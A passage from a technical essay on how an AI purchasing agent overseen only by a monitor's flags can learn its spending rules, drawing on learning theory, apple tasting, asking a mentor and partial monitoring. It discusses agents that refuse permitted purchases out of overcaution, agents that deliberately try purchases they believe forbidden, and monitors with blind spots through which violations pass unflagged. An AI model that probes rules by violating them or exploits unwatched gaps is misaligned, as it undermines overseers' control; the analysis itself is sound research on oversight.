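1. Take any candidate rule, such as a $500 limit on the list of ten.
2. Find a finite set of flags that the rule could produce. Angluin called this a *tell-tale*. For the $500 limit, a single flag at $550 will do.
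3. Check that no candidate that forbids strictly less could produce the same flags. Limits of $600 and above permit a $550 purchase, so the $500 limit passes.
4. A learner can identify the rule from flags, whichever candidate is true, if and only if every candidate has a tell-tale.

Once every example in the tell-tale has been flagged, the agent can safely adopt the candidate. If the true rule is different, it must forbid something that the adopted rule permits, and the agent will eventually see a flag for it. The total ban on new suppliers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of flags also fits a blacklist of only the flagged suppliers.

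Every finite list of candidates meets Angluin's condition, since each candidate more lenient than the true rule can be excluded by one well-chosen flag. A real company has a limited number of suppliers and sets its limits in cents, so Gold's theorem doesn't strictly stop a purchasing agent from learning the rule. The difficulty it exposes remains, though, because flags can't correct a guess that is too strict. Lange and colleagues also note that a learner in Gold's model generally can't tell whether it has reached its final answer, so the agent with 30 flagged suppliers could have the complete blacklist and not know it.

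The positive results also depend on every forbidden purchase appearing in the stream. If the monitor misses violations at random, they will still appear eventually, as long as the same kinds of purchase keep recurring. But violations that the monitor always misses never appear, so if it is mistakenly set to $600, even a learner that meets all of Angluin's conditions will conclude that the limit is $600. Gold also assumes that examples keep arriving whatever the learner guesses, but a purchasing agent that becomes too cautious stops receiving flags because it no longer makes purchases that would trigger them.

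### Acting without knowing the rule

An agent may not need to identify the rule to do its job. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting but required the learner only to produce new strings in the language, not to identify it. They proved that some learner can do this, after finitely many examples, for every countable list of candidate languages (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), including lists for which identification is impossible.

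A learner that sticks with the first candidate that fits its examples can fail. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that it may get stuck on a candidate that is too large, which no example will contradict. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead keeps a chain of candidates that fit, each contained in all the earlier ones. The algorithm then picks a new string from the last candidate in the chain among those it has examined so far. After enough examples, the true language joins the chain and every later candidate lies inside it, so the new strings are correct.

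How useful this result is to a purchasing agent depends on which kind of example the agent receives. From approvals, it can learn to keep placing permitted orders without knowing the rule. If the manager has approved a $450 chair, the agent can buy anything up to $450 without knowing whether the limit is $500 or $1,000, but it passes up a $480 chair that it could have bought. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between validity and breadth, because the algorithm may stay correct by leaving out much of the language.

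When the examples are flags, the same theorem guarantees only that the agent can learn to produce new examples of violations. An agent flagged at $620 knows that $650 is also forbidden. That helps it avoid some purchases, and an overseer could use such cases to test the monitor, but the agent still can't be sure that any particular purchase is allowed.

Karbasi and colleagues studied a different task: checking whether a language model ever produces false statements. Their detector receives a stream of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually decide correctly whether everything the model would produce is true. They proved that this is possible exactly when the detector could identify the full set of true statements, so it is impossible for most classes. If the detector also receives statements labelled as false, it can succeed for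 every countable class. It reports a problem once it finds that the model would produce a statement labelled false, and reports none until then.

That method uses only the false labels. Flags play the same role when an agent checks a fixed purchasing plan for violations, because it can compare the plan with a growing list of flagged purchases. To learn whether it is avoiding anything unnecessarily, the agent would instead need approvals as its negative examples, and it doesn't receive them. The table gives the answer for any countable list of candidate rules.

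| What the agent eventually receives | Can it tell whether its plan includes a forbidden purchase? | Can it tell whether its list of things to avoid includes a permitted one? |
|---|---|---|
| A flag for every forbidden purchase | Yes | Only if the forbidden sets meet Angluin's condition |
| An approval for every permitted purchase | Only if the permitted sets meet Angluin's condition | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

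So the result suggests that flags can help an agent find violations but are poorly suited to finding overcaution. "Yes" here means only that the agent's answer will eventually become right and stay right. The agent reports no problem by default until a flagged purchase turns up in its plan, and it can't tell a clean plan from one whose violation hasn't yet appeared. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong, both of which a company would want to know.

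### Is whatever was never forbidden allowed?

However well the agent reasons from its flags, it won't be able to tell from them whether some purchases are allowed, so it needs a default. It can assume that anything not forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call *natural liberty*, or that anything not allowed is forbidden, which they call *residual prohibition*.

People tend to choose between the two based on how they were taught the rules. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people taught by prohibitions inferred natural liberty, while people taught by permissions inferred residual prohibition. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults, who read about a farm with four barns (red, blue, yellow and green) and a rulebook for mice that "has only two rules". Half read that mice must not visit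 the red barn or the yellow barn, and half read that mice are allowed to visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible and how forbidden it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. In a companion experiment, another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn: how permissible? | Green barn: how forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
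| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 |

No one had mentioned the green barn, yet average answers to the same question were almost at opposite ends of the scale. The default was much less clear for obligations, where the average answer of 4.02 was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5 and individual answers varied widely. This is a problem for AI agents because people often instruct them by assigning tasks. An agent told to renew a contract with a named supplier knows what it must do but has to guess whether it may do anything else.

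People seem to infer liberty (that whatever isn't prohibited is allowed) from prohibitions more reliably than they infer the opposite from permissions. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) describes two studies, of 114 and 49 people, in which those taught prohibitions leaned reliably towards liberty, but the answers of those taught permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In a further study of 93 people, the two groups differed strongly. People who learned one rule of each type still tended towards liberty, so a few explicit approvals among many flags probably won't lead a person to treat everything else as forbidden.

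Young children are less likely to assume that an action is allowed when no rule forbids it. In Stegall and colleagues' sample of 4- to 6-year-olds, 25 of the 35 who learned prohibitions said the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which tested 120 children, reports that children taught prohibitions were restrictive about new cases until age 5.

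Nichols and Gaus predicted the adult pattern from *pedagogical sampling*, the idea that learners expect a teacher to know the rules and to choose the most informative examples. If only two barns are off limits, the quickest way to teach the rules is to name those two. Some participants reasoned similarly. One told Gaus and Nichols that if the green barn had been off limits, there would have been a rule about it.

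The inference is sound under those conditions. Participants in the replication had even stronger grounds for it, because the story stated that the rulebook contained no other rules. A monitor's flags, however, depend on which purchases happen to come up, rather than on which examples would teach the agent most. The case in question may never have come up.

How much this matters depends on c, the probability that the source would already have mentioned a kind of purchase if it were forbidden. If the source hasn't prohibited the purchase, the odds that it is forbidden are multiplied by 1 − c, just as they are after silence from a monitor with detection rate c and no false alarms. In the table, each kind of purchase starts with a 10% chance of being forbidden.

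| Where the list of prohibitions comes from | c | Chance that an unlisted kind is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A complete rulebook | 1 | 0% |
| A manager who has thought of 95% of the forbidden kinds | 0.95 | 0.6% |
| Flags from the whole company, where staff have tried 30% of the forbidden kinds and the monitor caught 80% of those | 0.24 | 7.8% |
| Flags on this agent alone, for a kind it has never tried | 0 | 10% |

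In the last row, the absence of a flag is no evidence. An agent that treats its record of flags as a rulebook would be making the same inference as the people in the barn experiment, but without the facts that justified theirs.

A record of flags may be especially misleading about the most obvious violations. If no employee has ever charged a family holiday to the company card, perhaps because everyone knew it wasn't allowed, the company has no flag for it. The agent has to infer that prohibition from its general knowledge of how companies work.

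A 7.8% chance of breaking the rule may be worth taking when little is at stake. If C is the harm from a violation and B is the benefit lost by needlessly passing up a permitted purchase, then buying has the lower expected loss when 0.078 × C is less than 0.922 × B, or when C is less than about 12 times B. Ordering an unfamiliar brand of pens would easily meet this condition, but signing a five-year lease probably would not. People in Nichols and Gaus's experiments were likewise less inclined to infer liberty when the action could cause harm.

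Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open, changing societies because it lets people explore new circumstances. The argument also applies to an agent when the monitor will probably catch its mistakes and the company can undo them. The agent has much more reason to ask first when a mistake is likely to go unnoticed or can't be undone. An overseer can also spare the agent much of the guesswork by saying whether its list is complete. The agent can assume natural liberty if it is told "These are the only things you may not buy", but not if it is told "these are the problems we have had so far".

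## Apple tasting, or learning when refraining teaches nothing

An agent that refrains whenever it is unsure commits few violations, but it also stops learning. If it wrongly believes a supplier is banned and nobody corrects it, it can discover the mistake only by placing an order it expects to be a violation.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formalised this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* and published a longer journal version in 2000. Their learner faces T cases in a row. For the purchasing agent, each round goes like this:

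1. A possible purchase comes up. The agent sees its details but not its label, which is 1 if the rule permits the purchase and 0 if the rule forbids it.
2. The agent predicts 1 by buying or 0 by refraining.
3. If the agent bought, it learns the label. If it refrained, it learns nothing.

Buying reveals the label only if the agent can take silence to mean that the purchase was permitted, so assume for now that the monitor is perfect, with d = 1 and f = 0. The agent can still err by making a forbidden purchase (a *false positive*), which the monitor flags, or by passing up a permitted one (a *false negative*), which nobody reports. Both count towards the agent's total errors, even though it never finds out about the false negatives.

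### Learning by occasional trials

Suppose the agent already has a learning program that works well when someone reveals the correct label after every case, whatever the agent did. Call this the ordinary learner. As long as some rule in the hypothesis class fits all the labels, it makes at most M+ false positives and M− false negatives. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert such a program into an apple taster:

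- If the ordinary learner would buy, the agent buys.
- If the ordinary learner would refrain, the agent buys anyway with a small probability p.
- After a purchase, the agent passes the label to the ordinary learner. After a refusal, it passes nothing, as if the case had never come up.

The ordinary learner now sees only some of the cases. Its guarantee holds for every sequence, though, so it also holds for the shorter one that it sees. The proof, which Raman and colleagues reproduce, adds up three kinds of mistake. When the ordinary learner wrongly says "buy", the agent follows it and gets a flag, which can happen at most M+ times. The random trials number at most pT on average, and at worst every one of them is a violation. Finally, when the ordinary learner wrongly says "refrain", a trial exposes the error with probability p, so the agent misses 1/p − 1 permitted purchases on average before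 each exposure. The ordinary learner needs at most M− exposures. The expected total is therefore at most

M+ + pT + M−/p.

More trials raise the second term and lower the third. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at p = √(M−/T), where each is √(T·M−). So the expected number of mistakes is at most M+ + 2√(T·M−).

Suppose the company permits exactly one supplier and the agent doesn't know which. An ordinary learner can refuse every supplier until it learns that one it refused was permitted, so M+ = 0 and M− = 1. Over 10,000 purchases, the best p is 1 in 100 and the bound is 200 mistakes.

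| Chance of a trial (p) | Trials, on average at most | Permitted purchases missed, on average at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

Mistakes become rarer as the agent gains experience. Over a million purchases the bound is 2,000, or 0.2% of purchases instead of 2%.

The formula weights M+ and M− very differently. Over 10,000 purchases, the first possible false negative adds 200 to the bound, while a possible false positive adds one. A designer who cares only about the total should therefore start from an ordinary learner that errs on the side of buying, even if ruling out one false negative means risking 150 extra violations.

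The same balance appears when switching between buying and refraining is expensive, for instance because the company has to open an account with a supplier and close it again. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner with the better of two fixed policies, always buying and always refraining, and adds a loss for every switch the learner makes. While refraining, the learner starts a trial of buying with probability κ in each round and continues it for as long as buying has done better than refraining since the trial began. Each completed trial adds at most one unit of loss and two switches, so the trials add about κT to the regret in total. Waiting for a trial worth continuing to the end adds about 1/κ. With κ near 1/√T, regret is again of order √T. If a learner only ever sees the loss of the action it takes, switching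 costs raise its regret to order T^(2/3).

### One forbidden supplier, one permitted supplier

Whether a smarter agent can avoid the square root depends on which rules are possible. If there are unlimited suppliers and the company forbids exactly one, the agent can buy from all of them until a purchase is flagged. After that one mistake, it knows the whole rule.

If the company permits exactly one supplier, no strategy does nearly as well. A proof by Raman and colleagues shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 purchases. An opponent who knows the agent's program offers 100 orders from one supplier, then 100 from another, and so on through 100 suppliers. For each supplier, the opponent works out the chance that the agent will try at least one of the 100 orders.

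- If the chance is at least a half, the opponent makes the supplier forbidden. The agent commits at least half a violation on average, and the opponent moves on.
- If the chance is below a half, the opponent makes this the one permitted supplier. More likely than not, the agent misses all 100 orders, an expected loss of at least 50.

If the opponent gets through all 100 suppliers without finding one the agent neglects, the half-violations also add up to at least 50. The best possible agent therefore makes between 50 and 200 mistakes in the worst case.

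| | One supplier forbidden | One supplier permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes if someone reveals every label | 1 | 1 |
| False negatives the ordinary learner must risk (M−) | 0 | 1 |
| Worst-case mistakes in 10,000 purchases under apple tasting | 1 | 50 to 200 |

This gives an overseer reason to treat the two situations differently. An agent can learn the exceptions from flags after few violations when nearly everything is allowed. When nearly everything is forbidden, naming the permitted supplier in the agent's instructions would prevent a long series of violations and missed orders.

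### Effective width and the three rates

The usual measure of how hard a class of rules is to learn has the same value in these two cases. This measure, the *Littlestone dimension* of a class H, written L(H), is defined using a tree of questions. Each question is about one purchase and has two branches, "forbidden" and "permitted". L(H) is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path matches the answers of some rule in H. It also equals the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner hears every label. The ten spending limits from $100 to $1,000 have L(H) = 3, because an opponent can roughly halve the list three times. Both supplier classes have L(H) = 1.

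Raman and colleagues introduced a lopsided version, in which a path ends as soon as it contains w "permitted" answers. AL_w(H) is the greatest depth at which the class can still match every path, and the *effective width*, W(H), is the smallest w for which AL_w(H) is finite. W(H) − 1 is the number of false negatives that an ordinary learner must risk to keep its false positives below some fixed number. When the company forbids one supplier, the learner need not risk any, so W = 1. When the company permits one supplier, a learner that never risks a false negative has to try every supplier it meets, and the number of flags has no limit. Risking one false negative is enough to limit the flags, so W = 2.

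Raman and colleagues proved that the best achievable number of expected mistakes, when some rule in the class is exactly right, lies between

⅛ · min{max{√((W − 1)T), L}, T} and AL_W + 2√((W − 1)T).

This leaves only three possible rates. If W = 1, the number of mistakes stays below a constant however long the agent works. If W is finite but at least 2, the number grows like √T. If W is infinite, which happens exactly when L is infinite, it grows in proportion to T. This last case arises, for example, when every purchase is of a new kind and the rule may allow or forbid each kind, because the agent then can't learn anything about the next purchase from earlier ones. The √T rate doesn't occur with full feedback, so it is due entirely to the lack of feedback after a refusal.

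Every finite class has W = 1, and a real company has finitely many suppliers, but the constant can still be very large. When W = 1, Raman and colleagues' learner buys whenever any rule that still fits the evidence would permit the purchase, so all its mistakes are violations, as with the closure algorithm. If there are ten candidate spending limits, the true limit is $100, and purchases arrive at $1,000, $900 and so on downward, the learner collects nine flags before it identifies the rule. With 5,000 suppliers and only one permitted, it could collect 4,999. Over 10,000 purchases, the agent would do far better with random trials and their bound of 200.

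The results so far assume that some rule in the class is exactly right. In the agnostic case, where even the best rule makes mistakes, Raman and colleagues showed that the best achievable regret lies between √(L·T/8) and 3√(L·T·ln T). The lower bound holds even for learners that see every label, so one-sided feedback adds at most a logarithmic factor in this case, and the plain Littlestone dimension is enough to describe the difficulty.

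The algorithm behind the upper bound gives each candidate rule a weight. The agent buys with a probability close to the weighted share of candidates that permit the purchase, but never below a small minimum. When it sees a label, it divides each candidate's loss by its probability of buying. So a label it had a 2% chance of seeing counts fifty times over, which on average makes up for the labels it didn't see. For the ten spending limits and 10,000 purchases, the minimum is about 1.1% and the regret is at most about 455.

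### Trials on a fixed schedule

An overseer might prefer an agent that doesn't choose at random whether to break a rule. Raman and colleagues gave a deterministic method for classes with L = 1. In the example with a single permitted supplier, the agent counts the orders it has refused from each supplier and, once a count reaches 100, accepts the next order from that supplier. At most 100 suppliers can reach that count within 10,000 purchases, so the agent commits at most about 100 violations, and it misses at most 100 orders from the permitted supplier. The bound, 1 + 2√T, is almost the same as for random trials.

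Chase and Mehalel (2025) showed in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a deterministic agent can learn every class that a randomised one can, provided some rule in the class is exactly right. The number of mistakes it makes grows at most like √(L·T·log T), compared with √(L·T) for a randomised agent, and for some classes the extra logarithmic factor is unavoidable.

The gap can widen when no rule is exactly right. Let k be the number of mistakes that the best rule makes. Chase and Mehalel proved that every class is one of three types:

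| Type of class | Mistakes of a randomised learner | Mistakes of a deterministic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | about k | about k |
| Hard | about k + √T | about √(k·T) |
| Unlearnable | proportional to T | proportional to T |

For a hard class with k = 25 and T = 10,000, these formulas give 125 and 500, ignoring constants and logarithms. A predictable schedule of trials is easier to announce and audit, but it may lead to several times as many mistakes when the manager is inconsistent.

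### Choosing which purchase to make first

All these bounds assume that someone else decides the order of the purchases. An office agent often has a queue and can choose the order itself. Devale and colleagues asked how much choosing the order helps when the agent can see all n purchases at the start.

Choosing the order of purchases helps a great deal when the rule is a spending limit. The agent buys the cheapest item, then the next cheapest, and stops at the first flag, so it makes at most one mistake, however many limits are possible. The agent that faced the purchases in descending order made nine mistakes. If the limit can be any amount, with no smallest unit, an opponent who picks the order can force mistakes in proportion to T, because there is always another price between the highest known to be allowed and the lowest known to be forbidden.

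It doesn't help much when only one supplier is permitted. If the queue holds 100 orders from each of 100 suppliers, the agent can test the suppliers one by one and risk 99 violations, or refuse everything and miss the 100 permitted orders.

Three quantities determine the rate. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of purchases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The *star number* (in full, the ∅-centered star number) is the size of the largest set of purchases such that one rule forbids them all and, for each purchase in the set, another rule permits it and forbids the rest of the set. The *self-directed dimension* is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case when it chooses the order of the purchases and is told every label.

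| Condition on the class | Worst-case mistakes on n purchases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Star number and self-directed dimension both finite | Constant | A spending limit |
| Star number finite, self-directed dimension infinite | Unbounded, but at most of order log n | A specially constructed class |
| VC dimension finite, star number infinite | About √n | One permitted supplier among unlimited suppliers |
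| VC dimension infinite | Proportional to n | Unlimited unrelated kinds of purchase |

In the method for the √n case, the agent first sets aside every candidate rule that permits only a few of the remaining purchases, because if one of those rules is true, refusing everything will miss few permitted purchases. It then buys the item that the largest number of remaining candidates permit. This is a good trial because a flag eliminates all the candidates that permit the item. When no candidates remain, the agent refuses the rest of the queue. If no rule in the class fits exactly, regret is about √n times the square root of the VC dimension, so even a spending limit with no smallest unit is learnable despite some inconsistent labels.

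### Estimating from features, with unequal costs

In practice an agent would judge purchases by features such as price, category and supplier history, and it would care more about some mistakes than others. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (2026) allows for both. In terms of the earlier C (the harm from a violation) and B (the benefit lost by a needless refusal), buying is worthwhile when the probability that the purchase is permitted exceeds

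α = C / (C + B).

If a violation is nine times as bad as a missed purchase, α is 0.9. The paper's first algorithm, LogCBPSide-AT, estimates the probability that a purchase is acceptable, with a margin of error. If the estimate is 0.85 and the margin is 0.08, the threshold of 0.9 lies inside the margin, so the algorithm buys to get feedback. It refrains only when the estimate plus the margin is below the threshold. Its regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. If the probability for every purchase is at least Δ away from the threshold, regret grows only like (log T)²/Δ, because the margin soon becomes too small to include the threshold.

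The other algorithm, LogCB-AT, usually takes the action that looks better. It takes the other one with a probability that shrinks as the estimated difference in loss grows, so it seldom tries a purchase that looks clearly forbidden. It works with any predictive model that learns well under log loss, a standard penalty for confident wrong predictions. The earlier *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) used Thompson sampling, in which the learner randomly draws a possible rule according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Both methods concentrate their trials on purchases that might plausibly be allowed, which seems a clear improvement on a flat 1% chance of buying anything.

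### When a violation costs more than a missed purchase

Most of these results have an obvious flaw as advice for an agent under oversight. They count a forbidden $900 desk and a needlessly refused box of printer paper as one mistake each, although buying the desk is much worse. In the example with one permitted supplier, up to 100 of the 200 expected mistakes are orders that the agent placed even though it thought they were probably forbidden.

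Part of the answer is to give violations more weight than missed purchases. Suppose one violation counts as much as C missed purchases. Trials then add C·pT to the loss, missed purchases still add M−/p, and the best trial probability falls to √(M−/(C·T)). With one permitted supplier, 10,000 purchases and C = 100, the agent tries 1 in 1,000 of the purchases it would otherwise refuse. It makes about 10 trial violations instead of 100, and it may miss about 1,000 permitted orders. Giving violations a hundred times the weight therefore cuts the trials only tenfold. Once C reaches 2,500, the guarantee is no better than refusing all 10,000 purchases, and the agent may as well not experiment. It would then avoid the permitted supplier indefinitely, a problem discussed later under selective labels.

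Denials help more, because a trial that the monitor blocks does little harm beyond taking up the reviewer's time. This depends on reliable detection. If d is 0.8, one forbidden trial in five goes through, and an agent that treats silence as permission will conclude that it has found a permitted supplier and keep ordering until the monitor flags a later order, if it ever does. An overseer may also reasonably object to an agent that keeps attempting things it believes are forbidden, even when every attempt is blocked.

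Some violations seem too serious to be assigned any finite loss. If a single mistake can be catastrophic, shrinking average regret is not enough. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has a tiny average loss, but its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of getting through, it needs a risk of about one in a million per step.

### Asking instead of trying

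Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent in this position. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees how risky its actions were. Its score is its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, multiplied together, and its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero.

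They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, so that an action the mentor recommended in one case is nearly as safe in a case close to it. This assumption alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Their impossibility proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where advice about one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks for advice on a shrinking share of steps never gets any for most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over a long run the risks accumulate until catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it completely.

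The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary learner could master, for example one with finite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm follows a standard learning method and occasionally asks the mentor at random, which limits how often the agent differs from the mentor. It also asks whenever the nearest case in which the mentor recommended the proposed action is too far from the current one, which limits the harm from any single error.

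In the supplier example too, the agent can ask questions instead of placing trial orders. If it asks the manager about 1 in 100 of the orders it would refuse, it asks at most about 100 questions in 10,000 purchases and still wrongly refuses about 100 permitted orders. It commits no violations, because its ordinary learner makes no false positives.

Catastrophes can also change what happens next. The apple-tasting bounds don't account for this because they apply to learners facing the same sequence of cases. An agent that signs a ruinous lease may have no money left for later purchases. If its score covers only the decisions it still faces, and every remaining choice is equally bad, it will appear to be doing as well as possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's entire run with the one the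 mentor would have had from the same starting point. In the paper's example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no agent can tell which is which without help. The paper proves that with a mentor, and under the same assumption about similar situations, both regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than time, even with no resets and infinitely many possible situations.

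These guarantees may take a very long time to become useful if the agent uses many features. In the 2024 paper, if n numbers describe each situation, the regret bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million steps with n = 1 are questions on 10% of steps and regret of 0.01. With n = 10, they are questions on 72% of steps and regret of about 0.5. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent with a good measure of similarity could do much better.

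The agent also inherits the mentor's faults, because the regret measures only how far it falls short of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no one can act as an almost always safe mentor for it. A mentor also has to answer questions, sometimes with approvals, which rejection-only oversight doesn't provide. A company that lets its agent ask a mentor should keep the questions few, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

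## Partial monitoring, or how the available signals limit learning

Partial monitoring is a general theory of repeated decisions in which the learner sees a signal instead of its loss. It covers trusting silence, making trial purchases and asking a manager. For a given set of signals, the theory gives the rate at which the best possible learner's regret grows.

Two matrices define a partial monitoring game, and the learner knows both. For each action and outcome, the *loss matrix* gives the learner's loss and the *signal matrix* gives what the learner sees. In each of n rounds, an opponent secretly picks an outcome and the learner picks an action. The learner then sees the signal, but neither the outcome nor the loss. Regret here compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight, not with the best rule.

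Each game therefore covers one kind of purchase. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps getting requests for software subscriptions. The rule forbids some of them because another department already has a licence, but the agent can't see which. With a perfect monitor, the two tables together look like this:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Loss 0, silence | Loss 1, flag |
| Refrain | Loss 1, no signal | Loss 0, no signal |

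Let v again be the share of these purchases that the rule forbids. The average loss per round is v for buying and 1 − v for refraining, so the agent should always buy if v is below a half and always refrain if it is above.

### Neighbouring actions and observability

An action's *cell* is the range of v for which it is best. Two actions are *neighbours* if their cells share a border, as those of buying and refraining do at v = ½. In games with many actions, a learner only has to compare neighbours, because any action that isn't the best has a neighbour that is better.

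To compare two neighbours, the learner needs the difference between their losses and not the losses themselves. Buying costs 1 less than refraining if the purchase is permitted and 1 more if it is forbidden. With a perfect monitor, the agent can recover this difference by scoring each silence as −1 and each flag as +1. In general, a game is *globally observable* if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, there are weights w such that

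loss(a, x) − loss(b, x) = the sum over all actions c of w(c, signal of c under x)

for every outcome x. The game is *locally observable* if the weights can be zero for every action except a and b. (Actions whose loss is always a fixed mixture of the losses of a and b may also have weights.)

The formula adds up signals from all the actions, but the agent takes only one action per round. The agent chooses that action at random and divides the weight of each signal by the probability of the action that produced it, as in the apple-tasting algorithm that weights candidate rules.

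Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the proof that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes is one of four types:

| Type | Condition | Lowest worst-case regret | Rate at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | About √n | 100 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | About n^(2/3) | 464 |
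| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Proportional to n | 10,000 |

The exponents come from a trade-off between the regret from learning and the regret from not learning. Suppose v is above or below a half by a small amount ε, and the agent doesn't know which. Finding out takes about 1/ε² informative signals. If the agent never finds out, the wrong choice adds about ε of regret per round, or εn in total. In an easy game, the informative actions could themselves be the best action and are only about ε worse if they aren't, so learning adds about 1/ε² × ε = 1/ε. The worst case for the agent is the ε at which the two regrets are equal, which is 1/√n and gives a regret of √n. In a hard game, each informative action adds a fixed amount of regret, so learning adds about 1/ε². The two regrets are then equal at ε = n^(−1/3), where both are n^(2/3).

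The last column of the table leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be large. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves a bound of 2mk^(3/2)√(3n ln k) for most easy games, where k is the number of actions, n is the number of rounds, and m is the largest number of different signals that any one action can produce. For the subscription game with a perfect monitor, k and m are both 2, so the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 1,630, whereas √n alone gives 100. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) describes the constants in the classification as poorly understood. The table is therefore a better guide to how regret grows than to how many mistakes an agent will make.

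Proving the classification took almost twenty years. Rustichini began the study of these games in 1999. In 2001, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer worked out which games are hopeless and found an algorithm with regret of at most order n^(3/4) for the rest. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz improved that bound to n^(2/3) in 2006. Lattimore and Szepesvári credit the lower bound for easy games to Antos and colleagues (2013) and the one for hard games to Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2014). They themselves contributed an algorithm that achieves regret of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, in every locally observable game. Earlier proofs had left out games with "degenerate" actions, meaning actions that are never the only best choice but can still provide information.

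The subscription game is easy with a perfect monitor, because buying produces all the signals the agent needs. The game can also be hard or hopeless, depending on what the company lets the agent see.

### A monitor with a blind spot

If the monitor never checks subscriptions billed through a reseller, and the agent can't tell which ones those are, the game has a third outcome.

| | Permitted | Forbidden, watched | Forbidden, unwatched |
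|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Loss 0, silence | Loss 1, flag | Loss 1, silence |
| Refrain | Loss 1, no signal | Loss 0, no signal | Loss 0, no signal |

Silence now follows both permitted purchases and unwatched violations. To recover the loss difference, the agent would have to give silence a weight of −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. A weight on the blank after a refusal doesn't help, because it adds the same amount in every column. So no choice of weights recovers the difference, and the game is hopeless.

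Suppose, for example, that one company permits every subscription and another forbids them all but monitors none of them. The agent never sees a flag at either company, so it behaves the same way at both. If it buys in a fraction p of 10,000 rounds, its regret is 10,000 × (1 − p) at the first company and 10,000 × p at the second. Whatever algorithm the agent uses, its regret is at least 5,000 at one of the two companies.

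*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) points out that a game can become much easier when the learner knows that some outcomes, or mixtures of outcomes, can't occur. Suppose the agent knows that unwatched violations make up at most 10% of subscriptions. If the monitor flags 30%, the rule forbids at most 40%, and the agent should buy. The agent is unsure whether to buy only when the monitor flags between 40% and 50%. At 45%, the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, and the wrong choice could mean a regret of 0.1 per round. The best guarantee is then a regret of about 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. This still grows in proportion to n, but a tenth as fast.

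For hopeless games, some theorists use a less demanding definition of regret that compares the learner with what it could have achieved given its signals. An agent can do well by that definition and still break the rule in every unmonitored case.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent can hold an order and ask the manager, who always answers correctly. Asking incurs a loss of c whatever the answer, while a violation and a missed purchase each incur a loss of 1. The agent can score "permitted" as −1 and "forbidden" as +1, which recovers the difference in loss between buying and not buying, even for purchases the monitor never watches. The game is no longer hopeless, but its regret rate depends on c.

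The threshold is c = ½, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between buying and refraining loses ½ per round on average, whatever the truth is.

If c is above ½, asking is never the best action. Buying and refraining are still neighbours, and the agent can't compare them using the signals from those two actions alone. It has to ask to get the information it needs, even though it knows that asking is worse, so regret grows like n^(2/3).

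If c is below ½, asking is the best single action whenever v lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.25, for example, the agent should buy if the rule forbids less than 25% of subscriptions, refrain if it forbids more than 75%, and otherwise ask every time. Buying and refraining are no longer neighbours, because the cell for asking lies between them. Each remaining pair of neighbours includes asking, and the answers reveal the difference between the two actions, so the game is easy and regret grows like √n.

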